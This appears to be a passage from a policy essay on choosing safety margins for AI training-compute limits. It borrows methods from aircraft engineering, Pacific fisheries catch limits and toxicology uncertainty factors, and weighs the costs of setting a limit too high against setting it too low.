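These margins could easily be too small. Barnett cites a range for algorithmic progress that goes up to 60-fold a year. At that rate, this progress and the expected gain from tools would together use up the whole margin of 176 within a year, even if every other estimate were exactly right. The errors also may not be independent. If AI speeds up research, for example, both training methods and tools could improve faster than expected. Adding those two errors in full raises the yearly margin from 176 to about 240.

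### The aircraft formula applied to compute

In the aircraft example, a safety factor of 1.5 put the point of failure about 2.6 standard deviations away, which gave a 0.5% chance of failure. A factor of 1.5 was enough because the load and strength were so predictable that one standard deviation was a factor of only 1.17. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3, keeping the chance of failure at 0.5% requires a safety factor of 3 raised to the power 2.56, or about 17.

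| One standard deviation of uncertainty | Factor needed for a 0.5% chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1.17 times (aircraft example) | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 6 |
| 3 times | 17 |
| 10 times | 370 |
| 32 times | 7,000 |

These factors cover random error alone, so the regulator still has to multiply them by the expected drift.

### Choosing a limit when D is uncertain

An error of a factor of 3 in D is optimistic, given that treaty proposals have ranged from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose instead that a group of experts puts the median at 10^27, so that D is equally likely to be above or below it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the limit with a 5% chance of being above D is

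27 − 1.645 × 1.5 = 24.5

or about 10^24.5 FLOP. For a 1% chance, z is 2.326 and the limit is about 10^23.5. On the same assumptions, these are the chances that D is already below some of the limits in use or proposed:

| Limit | Chance that D is lower |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 2% |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 9% |
| 10^26 (American threshold) | 25% |
| 10^27 (Aguirre's proposed ban) | 50% |

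The EU and American thresholds trigger duties, so a 9% or 25% chance is less alarming than it would be if they triggered a ban. None of these figures allows for drift. To last a year at the sixfold rate, the 5% limit would have to drop from 10^24.5 to about 10^23.8.

Fisheries managers on the US Pacific coast already set limits this way. Scientists estimate the largest catch a stock can sustain, then reduce it because the estimate may be too high. Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, give the formula:

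multiplier = e^(σ × z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate on a natural logarithmic scale, and z is the point on a bell curve that has the accepted chance of overfishing below it. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the council's scientific committee sets σ and the council recommends the accepted chance, which cannot exceed 45%.

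A table from the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019) shows that for a well-studied stock, σ is 0.50 in the first year and the formula cuts the catch by 6.1%. For the least-studied stocks, σ is 2.0 and the cut is 22.2%. These cuts are small mainly because the accepted chance is high. If the accepted chance were 5%, the cut for the well-studied stock would be 56%.

The formula would give a compute limit of about 6.5 × 10^26 if regulators accepted a 45% chance that D was below it. That is about 200 times the limit for a 5% chance, with the same beliefs about D.

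### Weighing the two mistakes

The accepted chance should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that every order of magnitude by which a limit is too high does harm H, and every order of magnitude by which it is too low loses benefits B. Let p be the chance that D is below the limit. Raising the limit slightly adds harm with probability p and gains benefits with probability 1 − p. The best limit is where the two balance:

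p × H = (1 − p) × B, so p = B / (B + H)

| Harm of overshoot compared with undershoot | Accepted chance | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10^27 |
| 19 times | 5% | 10^24.5 |
| 99 times | 1% | 10^23.5 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 10^22.4 |

By this formula, a 45% chance makes sense if overfishing is only about 1.2 times as bad as catching too little by the same proportion. That may be reasonable for a stock that can recover. Fishers also caught less than half the limit for 31 of 42 stocks or groups of stocks in 2024 (National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2025). AI companies would have more reason to train right up to the limit set by a ban.

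The accepted chance of an overshoot doesn't measure how bad it would be. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* makes this point about fisheries, where the same chance can mean mild overfishing of one species and severe overfishing of another. The formula above assumes that harm grows steadily with the overshoot, but an AI catastrophe could be just as bad slightly above D as far above it.

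For a catastrophe like that, the regulator should compare the benefit of a higher limit with the added chance of crossing D. If the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing one order of magnitude of permitted compute, the best limit in the example is about 10^21 FLOP, where the chance of crossing D rises at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per order of magnitude. Two people who agree completely about D could support limits a million times apart because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

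Better measurement of AI won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide. The fisheries system sensibly has scientists estimate the uncertainty and a council decide how much risk to recommend.

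### How toxicologists justified a factor of 100

Toxicologists also build a margin from separate parts, but they multiply the parts instead of combining them as a root sum of squares. In *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (2006), Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever compared their methods.

In the usual formula, as given by Clausen and Cantwell, toxicologists multiply a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans by another 10 for differences among people, and may multiply again for short studies, missing data and other concerns. Four factors of 10 make 10,000. If each factor covered 95% of cases and the errors were random and independent, combining their logarithms as the square root of the sum of squares would give a factor of only 100.

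Multiplying is less extreme than this suggests, because part of the animal factor is a known difference. A rat typically tolerates about four times as much of a chemical per kilogram of body weight as a person does, because smaller animals have faster metabolisms. The margin has to include that part in full, as it does drift.

The original factor of 100 was not calculated this way. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, describe it as arbitrary. Its early users expected it to cover several things, including the possibility that chemicals in food are more harmful in combination. By the early 1980s toxicologists no longer expected it to cover combined harm and explained it as the product of two tens, but they kept the factor at 100.

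In 1993 the toxicologist A. G. Renwick split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly it reacts. Renwick admitted that the limited data could justify a full factor of 10 for just one of the two parts covering differences between animals and humans, but chose values that still multiplied to 100. This avoided what Renwick called a "cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

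Later researchers used probability distributions to estimate how often a factor of 100 is too small. Their estimates ranged from less than 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals, depending largely on the distributions they chose. Martin and colleagues calculated from the analysis they trusted most that 100 would be too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals tested on rats.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still uses a default uncertainty factor of 100. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), Bennekou, Allende and colleagues recommend that international experts review the factor's scientific basis and that EFSA look into probabilistic methods. They didn't change the factor themselves because regulators around the world use it. A compute limit could become as hard to change if many countries wrote the same number into their laws.

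EFSA lets toxicologists replace part of the factor of 100 with measurements. If they know how much of a chemical builds up in the body, they can drop a factor of 4 and divide by 25. If even the lowest dose in a study did harm, EFSA prefers that they fit a curve to the data. If they can't, they divide by the spacing between doses, which is 4 if each dose was four times the one below it. Anthropic's old policy had to allow for the same kind of gap, because a model could grow fourfold between tests.

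### How far to trust the result

The bell curve for D is a guess, and the limit is very sensitive to the curve's standard deviation. The table varies only the standard deviation and keeps the median at 10^27 FLOP.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25.4 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.3 |
| 1.5 | 10^24.5 | 10^23.5 | 10^21.4 |
| 2 | 10^23.7 | 10^22.3 | 10^19.6 |

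The smaller the accepted chance, the more the limit depends on the tail, where there is the least evidence. Yet regulators often want very small chances. Koessler and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. In the table, accepting a chance of 1 in 10,000 could mean a limit of 10^23.3 or one about 5,000 times lower.

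The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose the experts think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the problem, in which case the median should be 10^24. Including this possibility lowers the overall median only slightly, from 10^27 to 10^26.8, but it lowers the 1% limit from 10^23.5 to about 10^22.

Even fisheries scientists, who have many past assessments to compare, had to raise their estimate of uncertainty, σ, from 0.36 to 0.50 for well-studied stocks. They had based the original figure on how much assessments of the same stock disagreed about its past size. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) warned in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* that the original figure might be too low, since a catch limit depends on the future and on how much fishing the stock can bear. AI researchers have no comparable record, because nobody has yet established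 D for any catastrophic capability.

Uncertainty is called deep when nobody can justify a single set of probabilities. Clausen and Cantwell describe a method by the philosopher Isaac Levi for such cases. The decision-maker considers several distributions, keeps every option that would be best under at least one of them, and picks the one with the best worst case. If overshoot is much worse than undershoot, this tends to favor the lowest of the remaining limits. But someone can always propose a wider distribution and get a lower limit, so the method works only if evidence rules out some distributions.

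Clausen and Cantwell give a more practical account of safety factors, comparing them to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds leaves too little time for slow reactions and four is more than most drivers need, but nobody derived the three seconds from exact probabilities. The compute calculation is also a useful rough guide. With the inputs for a yearly review, it gives good reason to prefer a margin of 100 to one of 10, but no reason to prefer 176 to 150.

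A larger factor also can't help much if the limit applies to the wrong quantity. The factor of 100 applies to one chemical at a time, but Martin and colleagues report that several chemicals can do harm together even when each is below its own harmless dose. Similarly, a limit on each training run doesn't control how many models a developer combines or how long those models reason. If a capability depends mostly on run-time computation, D may be far lower than tests of quick answers suggest, and a regulator would do better to limit run-time computation as well.

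### Alternatives to a wider margin

A regulator can often reduce the margin it needs. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the first example at a time while keeping the chance of failure at 5%.

| Change | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Yearly review, original inputs | 176 |
| Review every six months | 67 |
| D known to within a factor of 2 instead of 3 | 109 |
| Training compute counted perfectly | 169 |

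More frequent reviews reduce the margin most when the gap between them is long. Going from three years to one cuts the margin by a factor of about 70, while going from one year to six months cuts it by a factor of 2.6. Even continuous review would leave a margin of about 27 to cover errors in D and later improvements to a finished model. The gap also has to include the time it takes to change the limit, so if reviews are yearly and a new limit takes another year to become law, the margin has to cover two years.

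Automatic adjustment can deal with expected drift when reviews are rare. If the limit fell steadily by a factor of 6 each year, then with reviews every three years it would need a starting margin of only about 58 instead of 12,500. The limit would reach the same level after three years, but developers could do much more harmless training in the meantime. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of ability to adjust the limit but not to replace it, because nobody can test for dangers they haven't thought of.

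The Pacific fisheries have used a form of automatic adjustment since 2021. The cut for a well-studied stock grows from 6.1% in the first year to 10.0% in the tenth, because older assessments are less reliable guides to the stock's present size. A new assessment resets the cut. For Pacific sardines, σ grows faster, by 31% of its starting value each year, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Table of Scientific Uncertainty Buffers for Pacific Sardine* (2023).

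The adjustment soon met resistance from the industry. Between 2020 and 2025 the catch limit for canary rockfish fell by 58% and the one for shortspine thornyhead by 68%, partly because new assessments had changed the stock estimates. In 2025 officials put forward, as one option, raising the highest accepted chance of overfishing from 45% to 49.9%, which would have let the council shrink the first-year cut for a well-studied stock from 6.1% to about 0.1%. The 45% maximum was still in place in 2026, but the proposal shows that a small change in the accepted chance can nearly eliminate a margin, even if the formula stays the same.

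Using several tiers can reduce the burden of a low limit on developers. In the example with a median of 10^27, a regulator might require notification above 10^23.5 FLOP and inspections above 10^24.5, and ban training only above 10^25. Notification takes little effort, so it makes sense even where the chance of danger is 1%. But there would be a 9% chance that D was below the ban's threshold, so safety would depend on inspectors recognizing a dangerous model and stopping its training in time. Barnett warns that nobody can verify the deletion of every copy, which is a strong reason to inspect during training.

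Better measurement helps most when it reduces the largest error. Counting compute perfectly would barely change the margin in the table, but a better estimate of D would cut it by more than a third. In the example with the wider uncertainty, narrowing the standard deviation from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1 would raise the 5% limit almost sevenfold, if the median stayed the same.

A limit can also give companies a reason to pay for that evidence. When toxicologists start from the highest dose that showed no harm, a study with few animals tends to give a higher figure because it is more likely to miss a harmful effect. EFSA prefers the benchmark dose method, which starts from the lower end of the estimated range for the dose that causes a small, specified effect. A better study narrows the range and usually raises the permitted dose. If regulators based a compute limit on the lower end of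 the range for D, AI companies that wanted a higher limit would have to improve the tests, at the risk of finding that D was lower than they had thought.
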